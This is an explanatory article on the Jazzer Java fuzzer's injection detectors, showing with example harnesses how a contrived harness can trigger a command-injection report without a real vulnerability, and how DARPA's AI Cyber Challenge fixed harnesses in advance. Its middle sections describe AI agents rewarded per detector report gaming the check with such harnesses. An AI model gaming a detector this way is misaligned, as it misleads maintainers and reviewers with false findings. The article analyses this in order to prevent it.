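# Contrived fuzz harnesses that trigger injection detectors without a real vulnerability

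## Fuzz harnesses and detectors that watch dangerous functions

A contrived fuzz harness is a small test program that makes a security tool report a vulnerability the real software doesn't have. In fuzzing, a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. A fuzzer can't call most code directly, so someone has to write a short program, the harness, to connect them. The writer may now be an AI agent, and if it gets credit for every report the security tool produces, it can earn credit with a contrived harness without finding a real vulnerability.

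How this works depends on the tool. Jazzer, an open-source Java fuzzer from Code Intelligence, is a good example because its detectors are public and it has been used as a standard for comparison. According to Team Atlanta's *Jazzer+LibAFL*, the US defence research agency DARPA chose it as the baseline for the Java problems in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated bug-finding systems.

### From bytes to a function call

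The crudest fuzzers feed a program random bytes and wait for a crash, which works badly. An image parser, for example, rejects any file that doesn't start with the signature of a format it supports, so nearly all random files fail that first check and never reach the rest of the parser.

Coverage-guided fuzzing gets around this by recording which parts of the code each input runs. The fuzzer changes a few bytes of an existing input and runs the program on the result. If that run reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps the changed input as a starting point for later ones, so it only has to guess the signature once.

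Jazzer takes this loop from libFuzzer, an older C++ fuzzer, and adapts it to Java. Meumertzheim's *Java Fuzzing with Jazzer* describes a component that rewrites Java classes as they load, adding a numbered instruction at the start of every basic block (a run of code with no branches). The component combines each block's number with the previous block's, so it records the jumps between blocks as well as the blocks themselves. It also records comparisons, so when the program compares part of the input with the letters `GIF`, libFuzzer receives those letters and can insert them into a later input.

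All libFuzzer produces is bytes, though, and a library usually wants something else. The harness makes the conversion:

```java
public static void fuzzerTestOneInput(FuzzedDataProvider data) {
  String text = data.consumeRemainingAsString();
  Template page = new Template(text);
  page.render();
}
```

`Template` is an invented library that turns a page of text into a finished document, and `FuzzedDataProvider` is Jazzer's helper for converting raw bytes into strings and numbers. According to Team Atlanta, on each round libFuzzer passes a block of bytes to Jazzer, which converts them to the type the harness takes and calls `fuzzerTestOneInput`. When that method returns, libFuzzer regains control and prepares the next input. A log in Meumertzheim's 2022 slides, *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer*, shows 2,450 runs a second.

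Even a five-line harness like this one requires some judgement, because its author chooses which function to call and which of its arguments the fuzzer fills. Jazzer does not check either choice.

### Why nothing crashes

A fuzzer also needs an oracle, the automatic test that decides whether a run counts as a finding. The simplest oracle is a crash, which in Java means an exception that no code catches. C and C++ programs can read or write memory outside the bounds of an array without crashing, so their developers add a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when that happens. These checks can catch many serious bugs. According to Meumertzheim, memory mistakes cause roughly 65% of serious security bugs in projects whose language doesn't guard against them.

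CERT Secure Coding's *IDS07-J. Sanitize untrusted data passed to the Runtime.exec() method* defines command injection, which is not a memory error, as a failure to sanitize untrusted input that an application then uses to run an external program. Suppose the `Template` library lets a page name a program to filter its text, so that the line `filter: sort` makes the library start `sort`. Anyone who can submit a page can then start any program on the server.

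When an attacker uses this, the library passes a valid string to a valid function, the operating system starts a process, and `render` returns. Every memory access is in bounds. If the named program doesn't exist, Java throws an exception, but the surrounding code may well catch it. The worked example in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) wraps the call in two handlers, one of which catches every ordinary exception. So AddressSanitizer would have nothing to report, and neither would an oracle that detects only crashes.

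Flagging every new process wouldn't help either, since plenty of software starts processes for good reasons. This one is a vulnerability because an outsider chose the program.

Security researchers call a function like this a sink: it is dangerous when an attacker controls its argument. The usual remedy in fuzzing is a sink hook, a piece of code at the calls to the sink that inspects the arguments while the program runs. A sink hook that reports a finding on some sign of attacker control is an injection detector. (Jazzer's documentation says "sanitizer" or "bug detector".)

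Without a suitable detector, a fuzzer can run the vulnerable line repeatedly and report nothing. Meumertzheim gives the example of Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j that exposed a huge number of Java systems. His harness does little more than pass the fuzzer's string to the library's error-logging function, and Jazzer found the flaw in 284 seconds. But it could do so only after its developers had written a detector for the kind of network lookup that Log4Shell abuses and improved another part of the instrumentation, which he admits on the same slide was done with hindsight.

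### The command-injection detector, step by step

Java code usually starts a process by calling `ProcessBuilder.start()`. Inside the standard library, `ProcessBuilder` then calls a lower-level method, `ProcessImpl.start`, which does the work. Schneider, in *On the Fuzzing Hook*, prints a simplified version of Jazzer's detector, and it sits on that inner call. In outline:

```
before ProcessImpl.start(command, ...) runs:
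    if command equals MARKER:
        report "OS Command Injection"
    otherwise:
        guide the fuzzer from command towards MARKER
```

Jazzer adds its check where `ProcessImpl.start` is called, rather than inside the method. The call is in `ProcessBuilder`, which is part of Java's standard library. Code Intelligence's *Advanced options* notes that Jazzer doesn't normally instrument that library, so the detector names `ProcessBuilder` as an additional class to hook. According to Schneider, only `ProcessBuilder` uses `ProcessImpl` in Java, so this one hook covers every process that application code starts in the ordinary way.

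The detector treats the arrival of a fixed marker string at the sink as proof of injection. For commands, the marker is `jazze`. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes Team Atlanta's winning entry in the DARPA contest, gives the condition as an executable whose filename is `jazze`, so a path such as `/tmp/jazze` also counts. Fleischer and colleagues describe the condition more loosely, as a command that begins with `jazze`, but the filename version is safer to rely on because part of the *ATLANTIS* system constructs inputs to satisfy exactly that condition. The program doesn't have to exist, because the hook runs before Java tries to start it.

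An attempt to start a program named `jazze` suggests injection because no ordinary program has that name and ordinary code would not try to run it. The name presumably came from the fuzzer, and if the fuzzer could put it there, an attacker could put something worse there. This reasoning holds as long as the fuzzer's bytes arrive by a route that an attacker's bytes could also take.

On a match, the hook calls a Jazzer function that registers the finding. An ordinary exception would be unreliable because handlers like the ones in the example from Fleischer and colleagues could catch it. Code Intelligence's *Add Jazzer API method for reporting findings from hooks* explains that the function first stores the finding in a global variable and then throws an error that is hard to catch. Even if the program suppresses the error, the finding remains stored, and Jazzer reports it once the harness returns.

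When there is no match, the hook guides the fuzzer towards one. Code Intelligence's *Class Jazzer* documents `guideTowardsEquality` for this, which takes the string that arrived and the string needed for a match. A similar function, `guideTowardsContainment`, does the same for detectors that look for the marker anywhere inside a longer text, such as a query.

Without the hint, the fuzzer would have to guess all five bytes blindly. They have 256⁵ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and trying them all at 2,450 runs a second would take about fourteen years. With the hint, libFuzzer can paste `jazze` into the input. That fails if the program transforms its input, for example by decoding it from Base64, because the bytes that reach the sink then differ from the bytes in the input. For such cases libFuzzer has an optional value profile mode, which keeps inputs that make the string at the sink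 match more of the forty bits in `jazze`. Meumertzheim says that when the fuzzer can improve the match bit by bit, the time needed grows linearly with the length of the string instead of exponentially.

In the `Template` example, the fuzzer first picks up the word `filter:` from a comparison inside the library. When a later input contains `filter: x`, the library tries to start a program named `x`, and the hook gives the fuzzer the target string. After a few changes, the page contains `filter: jazze` and Jazzer prints its report.

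Real targets are much harder for a fuzzer. Fleischer and colleagues' worked example comes from a DARPA practice problem built on Jenkins, a server that automates software builds. The planted backdoor starts a process only if the web request has a header named `x-evil-backdoor` whose value has the same SHA-256 hash as a particular phrase. Matching some bits of a hash doesn't help a fuzzer match the rest, so the value profile doesn't help it get past the check. Once an input passes, the `jazze` part is easy.

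Gondar's developers tested Jazzer on 54 known or planted vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects. For each of 53 harnesses, they ran 50 copies of the fuzzer for 24 hours, using more than seven years of processor time. Jazzer reached the vulnerable sink in 29 cases and triggered the detector in 8. In 18 of the other 21, complicated exploitation logic stopped it, such as a requirement that the input be a well-formed archive or XML document. Gondar adds language-model agents that read the code and construct inputs, and its best configuration triggered the detector in 41 cases.

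So it is hard to trigger a detector on a real vulnerability with plain fuzzing, and agents make it much easier. But these figures only measure misses. Every case in the benchmark is a vulnerability by construction, and the researchers made sure that the harnesses call each library as intended. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how often a detector fires when there's no vulnerability.

### Other detectors

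Jazzer applies the same idea to many other sinks. Some of its detectors check for an exact name, and others check for a sign that outside text has broken out of the place meant for it.

| Class of bug | Sink | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | `ProcessBuilder.start()` | The program to start has the filename `jazze` |
| Unsafe reflection (loading a class by name) | `Class.forName` | The class name is exactly `jaz.Zer` |
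| Remote JNDI lookup (the Log4Shell flaw) | A lookup in Java's naming service | The fuzzer controls the remote address, for instance one that starts with `ldap://g.co/` |
| LDAP injection | A query to an LDAP user directory | Unescaped input reaches the query |
| Path traversal | Opening a file by its path | The path leads outside the permitted folder |

The class name in the second row comes from Team Atlanta, who warn that a single wrong character makes the attempt fail. The path-traversal row follows Meumertzheim's sketch of an example detector, and the version that ships with Jazzer may differ in detail. According to Jazzer's README, reproduced in Socket's package listing *com.code-intelligence:jazzer*, users can adjust the detectors for path traversal and server-side request forgery (tricking a server into making network requests for an attacker) while the fuzzer runs.

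Fleischer and colleagues also mention detectors that the table leaves out, for SQL injection and for unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds Java objects from untrusted data. The list keeps growing. The notes for version 0.27.0 on SourceForge (2025) include new guidance for FreeMarker page templates and several small expression languages.

pkg.go.dev also documents Go functions with the same two names, which steer libFuzzer in the same way. They provide only the guidance half of the design, so a Go detector would still need a hook that recognises and reports a hit.

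### What the hook receives, and where the harness runs

Code Intelligence's *Annotation Interface MethodHook* lists everything that Jazzer passes to a hook that runs before its target: the method, the object it belongs to, the arguments, and a random number that identifies the call site. The command-injection detector bases its decision on the first argument alone. The call-site number would reveal little about the caller anyway, because the hooked call is inside `ProcessBuilder` and is the same no matter what code used `ProcessBuilder`. Jazzer prints a stack trace with each finding, and a person can read the caller's name there, but the detector's test doesn't use it.

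Jazzer is an in-process fuzzer, so the harness, the library and the hooks all run in one Java virtual machine. Jazzer also instruments the harness, which comes first in the list of instrumented classes in Schneider's sample output, ahead of the code it tests. When the harness starts a process, the call therefore goes through the same hook as when the library starts one, so a contrived harness can trigger the detector without a vulnerability in the library.

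## How a harness can trigger a detector without a vulnerability

Whether a report of command injection shows a real vulnerability depends on how the marker string reached the sink. For example, a website uses an invented Java library called `Publisher` to turn uploaded files into web pages. Each kind of file has its own converter, a separate program with the same name as the file extension it handles.

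```java
public class Publisher {
  public void convert(String fileName) {
    if (!fileName.matches("[a-z0-9]+\\.(doc|png|txt)")) return;
    String program = fileName.substring(fileName.indexOf('.') + 1);
    runConverter(program, fileName);
  }

  void runConverter(String... command) {
    new ProcessBuilder(command).start();
  }

  /** Runs the given command. */
  public void runHook(String command) {
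    new ProcessBuilder(command).start();
  }
}
```

The website passes the names of uploaded files to `convert`. This method accepts only lower-case letters and digits followed by one of three extensions, and it passes the extension to `runConverter` as the program to start. `runConverter` is internal, so code outside the library's own package can't call it. `runHook` is public, and a programmer might use it to run a command that clears a cache after each conversion. (The name has nothing to do with sink hooks.)

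Now take four harnesses. Each begins by turning the fuzzer's bytes into a string called `text`, and they differ only in the next line:

```java
new ProcessBuilder(text).start();     // harness A
new Publisher().runConverter(text);   // harness B
new Publisher().convert(text);        // harness C
new Publisher().runHook(text);        // harness D
```

Both listings leave out the code that catches the exception Java throws when a program doesn't exist. Without that code, Jazzer would report the exception the first time the harness tried to run a made-up program name.

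### Following the string

Harness A never calls the library. If the fuzzer's first string is `q`, the harness tries to start a program named `q`, and Jazzer's hook steers the fuzzer towards the marker. Soon `text` is `jazze`, and Jazzer reports a critical OS command injection. It would report this even if `Publisher` were deleted. An attacker gains nothing, because the dangerous call is in the harness, which nobody installs on a web server.

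By default, Jazzer applies its hooks to every class outside Java's own packages, and Schneider describes an option that excludes chosen classes. Excluding the harness wouldn't stop it from triggering the detector, because the hooked call is inside `ProcessBuilder`, which has to stay hooked for the detector to work.

Harness B does use the library. Java lets any class that declares itself part of a package call the package's internal methods, so the harness only needs one extra line at the top of its file. It passes the string to `runConverter`, which uses it as the name of the program to start, and this triggers the detector as before. This time the stack trace contains a library method, which makes the report look much more convincing. But there is still no vulnerability, because an outsider can only reach `runConverter` through `convert`, which only passes it `doc`, `png` or `txt` as the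 program.

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that if a harness causes a crash, some harness that calls only public functions must be able to cause a crash at the same line of the library. Harness B breaks this rule because neither public method of `Publisher` can make the line in `runConverter` start `jazze`. FuzzingBrain, the same project's blog, gives an example from libpng, a C library that reads PNG images. A harness calls the internal function `png_handle_IHDR` directly and causes a crash that no actual PNG file could produce.

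With harness C, most strings fail the check and `convert` returns at once. If the fuzzer produces `a.doc`, the library starts `doc` and the hook steers the fuzzer towards `jazze`. The fuzzer then tries `a.jazze`, which also fails the check, so it never reaches the sink and the detector doesn't trigger, however long the fuzzer runs. If the library lacked the check, `a.jazze` would correctly trigger the detector, because an attacker could upload a file with a name like that. Harness C is the only one of the four whose result depends on whether the library validates its input.

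(Silence is weaker evidence in real software, where nobody can read the answer off one line. The developers of *ATLANTIS* found that a fuzzer alone often struggled to trigger this detector even on paths that met the checks before the sink, and sometimes never managed it.)

Harness D calls a public method in the way its documentation allows, and the detector fires. Whether an attacker gains anything depends on who controls the command passed to `runHook`. If the command comes from a settings file that only the server's administrator can edit, the administrator could have run the program anyway. If the website passes a form field to `runHook`, every visitor can run programs on the server. `Publisher`, the harness and the report are the same in both cases.

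### Nothing in the way

Jazzer's developers designed the hook's hints to help the fuzzer through real code, but the hints work best when there is little code between the fuzzer's input and the sink. In harnesses A, B and D, the fuzzer's string reaches the sink unchanged, so libFuzzer can insert the marker directly. Fleischer and colleagues note that Jazzer's feedback solves this simple case. Even if the fuzzer had to find the marker's forty bits one at a time, at a thousand runs per bit, it would take about sixteen seconds at the speed in Meumertzheim's log.

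By contrast, one contest problem that *ATLANTIS* describes has a real path to a command injection, in the code that reads gzip files in Apache Commons Compress, a Java compression library. The input has to declare the right compression method, leave certain reserved flags unset, pass two more checks, and carry the marker as the file name that reaches the sink. A harness that passes the file name straight to `ProcessBuilder` skips all of this.

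A contrived harness also avoids the obstacles that stopped Jazzer at the sinks it reached in the Gondar benchmark. Most of those failures came from complicated exploitation logic, but Fleischer and colleagues also found two cases where the detector's condition needed longer inputs than Jazzer's hints could help build, and one where the sink used a function for which Jazzer gave no hints. A contrived harness lets the fuzzer fill the sink's argument directly, and its author can choose a sink for which Jazzer does give hints.

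A harness that contains the line `new ProcessBuilder("jazze").start()` triggers the detector on its first run, whatever the input. This is easy to spot, and FuzzingBrain's published checklist covers it by requiring that the fuzzer's bytes reach the arguments of the function under test. It also rules out harnesses that contain their own copy of library code, since the copy could leave out a check that the original makes.

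Other versions are harder to spot. Many libraries accept code from the caller and run it on each item they handle. A harness can supply code that starts a process. The stack trace will then show the library calling the code that called the dangerous function, even though that code came from the harness.

A harness can also change the library's settings. Code Intelligence's *Potential Remote Code Execution in HSQLDB* (2022) describes a Jazzer finding in HSQLDB, a Java database, where an SQL statement could by default call any static method of any available Java class. The maintainers accepted the report and changed the default. From version 2.7.1, whoever runs the database has to list the classes that statements may use, though the list can include wildcards. A harness could therefore restore the old behaviour with one line that sets a broad enough wildcard before running the fuzzer's SQL.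 It would call only public functions and run unmodified database code. Only the setting would be unrealistic, unless some users configure their databases this way.

### What memory checkers have that injection detectors lack

AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, such as a read past the end of an array, which are bugs no matter who supplied the input. An injection detector reports that a marker string reached a sink, but that indicates a vulnerability only if the string came from someone who shouldn't be choosing which program runs. `runHook` is meant to start whatever program its caller names, so a harness that passes it the marker can trigger the detector without showing a vulnerability.

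SEI, the Carnegie Mellon institute behind the CERT coding rules, includes this condition in its rule on commands, which requires a program to sanitize any string from outside its trust boundary before running it as a command. The trust boundary separates data an attacker may control from data the software may assume is safe. In a live web application, one can look for this boundary where requests arrive, but a fuzzing run has no requests. Its only outside data is the fuzzer's bytes, and the harness determines where they go. Writing harness D therefore amounts to claiming that an attacker may control the argument of `runHook`, and Jazzer cannot check that claim.

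Jazzer reports every attempted network connection that a harness has not declared as expected. If a harness tests a library that downloads web pages and has no such declaration, it will produce a finding as soon as the library tries to download a page. Code Intelligence's *Class BugDetectors* documents the function that declares expected connections, by host and port if necessary. Its example harness parses an image and then uploads it, and permits connections only during the upload.

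Tools that analyse code without running it often have their own list of places where outside data enters. The standard queries of CodeQL, one such tool, report a sink only if data can reach it from a listed source, such as a network connection. Fleischer and colleagues use CodeQL to find sinks for Gondar but drop the source requirement, partly because in fuzzing the attacker's data enters through the harness, which CodeQL's list may not include. Without that requirement, there would be no independent check on where harness D places the boundary.

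A harness can also trigger a memory checker when the library has no vulnerability. If a harness calls `parse(data, size + 100)`, the library reads a hundred bytes too many, AddressSanitizer stops the program, and the stack trace points at `parse`. FuzzingBrain lists other harness errors with the same effect, including passing null pointers or freed objects. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 C and C++ harnesses that open-source projects had been running for years and found errors in 53, of which 14 produced false memory reports. An earlier tool that they cite discarded about 94% of its crashes as misuse of the library.

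So a contrived harness can produce a false memory report as well as a false injection report, and each takes one line. A reviewer can expose the false memory report by checking the harness against the library's documentation, which will say that the number passed as `size + 100` must be the length of the data. The same check would miss harness D, which breaks none of the library's rules. Even harness A uses `ProcessBuilder` correctly. To decide about D, the reviewer has to know something about the applications that use the library, and that information may not be in the library or the harness.

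### The cheapest report

Suppose an AI agent writes the harness and receives a reward for each report, such as money or a training score.

A report of a real vulnerability is expensive to produce. The software must contain a vulnerability, and the agent must find it and construct an input that passes every check on the way to it. Running Gondar on its benchmark cost $3,051 and triggered the detector for 41 vulnerabilities, about $74 each, even though the projects were known to contain a vulnerability and the harnesses were already written. Sheng and colleagues' system wrote and tested harnesses for an average of $1.65 each. The two figures come from different languages and tasks, so their ratio means little. Still, a contrived harness costs roughly as much as any other harness and works on software with no vulnerabilities, so it is the cheapest way to get a detector report if the report is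 all that counts.

How much this matters depends on what earns a bounty. Sheng and colleagues' system earned a $120,000 bounty for bugs in projects that their sponsor had chosen or whose maintainers had agreed to work with them, and the sponsor reviewed those bugs independently. Harness A would have earned nothing under that review, but it would have earned as much as a real vulnerability if the sponsor had only counted Jazzer's reports.

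An agent can produce a contrived harness without intending to deceive anyone. An agent told to revise its harness until Jazzer finds something might write harness C, get no findings, and reasonably conclude that the fuzzer isn't getting deep enough into the library. It then calls a method closer to the sink, which is harness B, and Jazzer immediately reports a critical finding. The agent has followed its instructions and may well describe the result as a vulnerability in good faith. This process discards harnesses that produce no findings and keeps those that do, and on a library without vulnerabilities, every harness that produces a finding is contrived.

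### Honest mistakes and deliberate gaming

An agent that knew what it was doing could have written exactly the same harness B, and so could a library developer with a good reason to test `runConverter` by itself. Sheng and colleagues exempt harnesses written by a library's own developers from their rule about public functions, since those developers can decide for themselves to cross a boundary. Their agent follows the rule when it can. When no public function leads to the target code, it calls an internal one and tries to keep as many of the library's checks as possible. Harness A looks worse, but someone checking that the detector was switched on would write the same code.

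The best-documented mistakes of this kind come from people. In 2022, Code Intelligence was using Jazzer to add Java projects to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. In August, Schaich (2022), in *Goolge OSS-Fuzz Integration*, told the developers of a MySQL library that fuzzing had proved very effective, with no false positives. But in November, Mark Thomas, a developer at the Apache Software Foundation, wrote that Code Intelligence's tests had produced 39 vulnerability reports for the web server Tomcat in a little under three months, and that none was a valid security issue. He attributed 31% to broken tests and described 52% as false positives and 18% as minor bugs.

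Thomas attributed every false positive to a wrong assumption about whether the input was supposed to be trusted, which is the question harness D leaves open. He doesn't say which detectors fired, so some of the reports may have been ordinary exceptions rather than injection findings. He warned that if other Apache projects saw similar rates of false positives, Apache Commons, the foundation's collection of small Java libraries, would have to ask for its components to be removed from OSS-Fuzz. An engineer at Code Intelligence replied by offering to agree with the maintainers on which attacks to test for.

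One Apache Commons case looks a lot like harness D. JXPath is a library that looks up Java objects with XPath, a query language. According to *CVE-2022-41852*, an October 2022 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker who controls the query can load any available Java class and so run code. The report came from OSS-Fuzz, and the tests used Jazzer. NVD put the flaw in the same category as Jazzer's unsafe-reflection detector, although the entry doesn't name the detector that fired. Soon after publication, Wagner, who had set up the tests, wrote in *OSS-Fuzz Integration of JXPath* (2022) that all the reported issues were still valid. The maintainers disagreed. By 10 November the entry carried a note that OSS-Fuzz had ignored JXPath's intended security context, and on 21 November Google withdrew the entry. Apache Commons warns in its security model that its libraries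 typically expect input that is trusted or already checked by the application.

But some applications do pass outsiders' queries to JXPath. Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-5014 · Apache · Apache Commons Jxpath* (2022) connects the same flaw to older versions of GeoServer, a server for map data, where a remote attacker could run code through ordinary map requests. Miggo's *CVE-2024-36404* describes a similar problem in GeoTools, a mapping library, for applications that let users supply XPath queries. The JXPath harness accurately showed what the library does with a hostile query, and the dispute was over whether the library should have to guard against such queries.

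There appears to be no published case of an agent deliberately gaming an injection detector with a contrived harness. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a deliberate case would look like a mistake without a record of the agent's reasoning. There is also little reason to think that agents write contrived harnesses by default. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports that agent-written Java harnesses caused 14 crashes in two libraries during a 12-hour run, with no false positives. Those crashes were uncaught exceptions, though, so they are little guide to what the same agents would do with a detector that fires on a five-letter word.

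## The case for fixing the harness in advance

Fixing the harness in advance prevents an agent from writing a contrived one. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, competing systems supplied only the input to harnesses that the organisers provided, and competitors earned no points for harnesses of their own.

The contest tested this approach when a loophole in the scoring would have been worth a lot of money. The top three teams would win $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, a post by Trail of Bits, which later came second. *SoK*, a retrospective on the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the seven finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges made from open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model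 credits.

### What a team could submit

To claim a vulnerability, a system had to send a proof of vulnerability (PoV). In general, a PoV is an input, or an input with a program, that reproduces the vulnerability on demand. AIxCC accepted only the input. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists what a PoV contained:

- the identifier of the challenge
- the name of one of the supplied harnesses
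- the build options, which were the sanitizer to switch on, the fuzzing engine and the processor type
- the bytes to pass to the harness

The form had no field for harness code. The engine was always libFuzzer and the processor type was always x86-64, so in practice a system chose a harness, a sanitizer and some bytes.

The organisers then ran the bytes through the named harness on their own infrastructure. By default they ran them 100 times, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the repetition mattered for at least one bug that caused a crash only on the second run.

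One finalist's paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), writes the task as a formula. H is the set of supplied harnesses and S is the software:

```
find (h, san, I) with h in H
such that Trigger(h, san, I, S) = True
```

Here h is a harness, san is a sanitizer and I is an input. The requirement "h in H" is important because when h has to come from a fixed set, whether a solution exists depends on the software. If h could be any program, harness A from the previous section would satisfy the condition for every S, including software with no code.

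Competitors could still change the tools on their own machines. Among the finalists, Team Atlanta patched Jazzer's detectors and Shellphish loosened them. A looser detector can help during a search because it fires on inputs that are close to working. But loosening one couldn't earn a team points, because the organisers tested each PoV with their own build. A system could also write a private harness to explore a function, as long as it then found an input that worked through a supplied harness.

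### Points and penalties

For the AIxCC final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as one that enables a "harness-reachable crash". Code is normally considered reachable if outside data can get to it from an entry point of the real software. The harness stood in for that entry point, so the quality of the definition depended on the quality of the harness.

A PoV earned 2 points multiplied by a time factor:

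```
time factor = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)
```

Challenges that covered a whole codebase lasted 12 hours. A PoV submitted after three hours had a time factor of 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and earned 1.75 points. One submitted at the deadline earned 1 point.

An accuracy multiplier then applied to everything the team earned on that challenge:

```
accuracy multiplier = 1 - (1 - r)^4
```

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total of accurate and inaccurate ones. Suppose a team sent the PoV above and one other that the organisers couldn't reproduce. Then r is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9375, and the team's 1.75 points become 1.64. If only one submission in ten was accurate, the multiplier would be 0.34 and the team would keep 0.60 points. A team therefore loses little for an occasional mistake but a lot for sending in many guesses.

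Theori, another finalist, had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty for inaccuracy, which took away 16.3 points and dropped it to third place. At the announced prizes, that cost it $1.5 million.

Submitting more PoVs didn't help either. A team could score only once for each vulnerability. If it sent several PoVs for the same one, only the last counted, and that one had a lower time factor because it arrived later. Extra PoVs therefore lowered a team's score, though not its accuracy. A system called Lacrosse generated more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Its team's PoV score for the whole final was 1.5, but it would have done very well under a scheme that awarded points for each detector report.

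### Faults in the harness itself

Supplied harnesses can have bugs too, so DARPA added a rule requiring a PoV to show a problem in the challenge's source code, not just in the harness. A PoV that reproduced reliably but showed only a harness fault scored nothing. It also did not lower accuracy, unlike a PoV that failed to reproduce.

This leniency makes sense when the competitor didn't write the harness, since it may have no good way to tell whether the harness or the target caused a crash. It would be a bad rule for agents that write their own harnesses, because they could try to get contrived ones past the reviewers without being penalized for failing.

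The organisers were stricter about patches, the code changes that teams submitted to repair vulnerabilities. A patch that removed a vulnerability by editing the harness scored nothing and reduced the team's accuracy. Under the guide, teams could also be disqualified for patches that hid a bug from the detector, for example by moving the dangerous code into a separate process.

After the round, the organisers could audit submissions with further automated checks and human review. They admitted that they couldn't rule out loopholes in the scoring, and the grounds for disqualification included exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities. Fixing the harness therefore greatly reduced the need for human review but didn't eliminate it.

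Teams in the contest did submit code in the form of patches, and code is hard to judge automatically. Zhang and colleagues gave two ready-made patching agents the contest's vulnerabilities and tested each patch by building the software, rerunning the PoV and running the project's own tests. Human reviewers then rejected 20 of the 53 passing patches from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other, in a review that took two person-weeks. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But someone would still have to read the patches to find them, and a contest that accepted harnesses would have the same problem.

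### Why the organisers supplied harnesses

It would be easy to assume that AIxCC fixed its harnesses to stop contrived ones. The documents give other reasons.

One argument for fixing the harness in advance was that the tools already existed. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) says the organisers modelled each challenge's packaging on Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Google (2024) told competitors that standard fuzzers such as libFuzzer and Jazzer were straightforward to use on the C and Java challenges because the challenges had the same interface as OSS-Fuzz.

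Another reason was that the organisers had to do a lot of engineering for each project in the semifinal. They reduced this work in the final by basing every challenge on OSS-Fuzz. They also helped to add important projects that the service didn't yet cover.

The organisers also needed to reproduce results automatically. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), the first public draft of the rules, required automated scoring and already defined a PoV as data passed to supplied harnesses. As an example of output that the organisers wanted to improve on, it described a fairly simple CodeQL query that had found a real flaw in the Linux kernel, but as one of 60 candidates that a person would have to sort through. A PoV for a known harness needs no sorting, because a script can run it. AIxCC's version of OSS-Fuzz has a `reproduce` command that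 takes a project name, a harness name and a file of bytes, nearly the same items that teams submitted.

None of this mentions competitors writing harnesses to fool a detector. The request for comments did say that teams should work on finding and repairing vulnerabilities rather than on defeating the scoring algorithm, which could be read as covering contrived harnesses. The semifinal guide is more specific. The organisers were worried about systems that guess or that query the scoring server to learn about a challenge, and they introduced the accuracy multiplier to discourage this.

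Trail of Bits sent comments on the draft and didn't raise contrived harnesses either. The company worried that language models might remember published vulnerabilities, that competitors would know the projects in advance, that the sanitizers might distinguish too finely between similar bugs, and that the scoring ignored how much a patch slowed the software down.

The silence is unsurprising because the first draft already fixed the harnesses in advance, so nobody had a reason to discuss the alternative. Fixing them also prevents contrived harnesses. This is an inference from the rules, but a safe one, because a team has no way to submit harness A.

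### What the systems found

A fixed harness is only useful if agents can still find vulnerabilities through it. The scored challenges contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Going by the categories Zhang and colleagues list, ten of the Java vulnerabilities are of kinds that injection detectors look for: four path traversals, two command injections, three server-side request forgeries, and one injection into Log4j's expression language.

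As a baseline, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same challenges, using only harnesses that led to a planted vulnerability. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run found it.

| Language | Planted vulnerabilities | Found by parallel fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Java | 23 | 4 (17%) |

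Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The Java programs needed more structured input, such as valid XML, and OSS-Fuzz had worse starting inputs for them. Many of the Java bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

The last reason doesn't apply to the injection bugs, but fuzzing did badly on those too. The finalists' systems found 14 Java vulnerabilities that the fuzzers missed. Zhang and colleagues' examples of these include eight of the ten injection bugs. To trigger them, a system had to, for instance, build a PDF containing a particular kind of form, compress its input so that the program would unpack the attack, or choose characters that Unicode normalisation would turn into a forbidden path. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to language models, which can read the code and work out what input it needs.

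One of the eight is a command injection in Commons Compress, behind a check involving some arithmetic. The baseline ran its harness for up to 288 core-hours without triggering the injection, while Harness A triggers the same kind of report in seconds. If the harness is fixed in advance, an agent has to get past the check to earn its points, which is a strong argument for fixing it.

The contest made the search easier than it would be in practice. For six of the eight bugs, the organisers gave the systems a recent code change and asked only for vulnerabilities that the change had introduced or exposed, so the systems knew roughly where to look. The organisers had also planted each bug where some harness could reach it.

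No one ran the same contest with harnesses written by the teams, so it's unclear how many contrived reports the rules prevented. The rules may have prevented many, or the teams might have behaved well without them. In either case, a team that scored points for an injection bug had found bytes that reached the sink from a harness it didn't write.

Some later research, including the Gondar benchmark, also gives agents finished harnesses and asks them only for inputs.

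### Code that no harness reaches

The drawback of fixing the harness in advance is that nobody searches the code it doesn't reach. The semifinal guide told competitors that the harnesses would not exercise all of a project's functions, and that the harnesses determined which parts of the source code were relevant.

Suppose the organisers had used `Publisher`, the invented library from the previous section, and supplied one harness for its image code. Suppose also that `convert` didn't check file names, so any visitor to the website could start programs on the server. A system that read the code might notice the flaw at once, but it would get no points for a PoV because no harness would reach the flaw.

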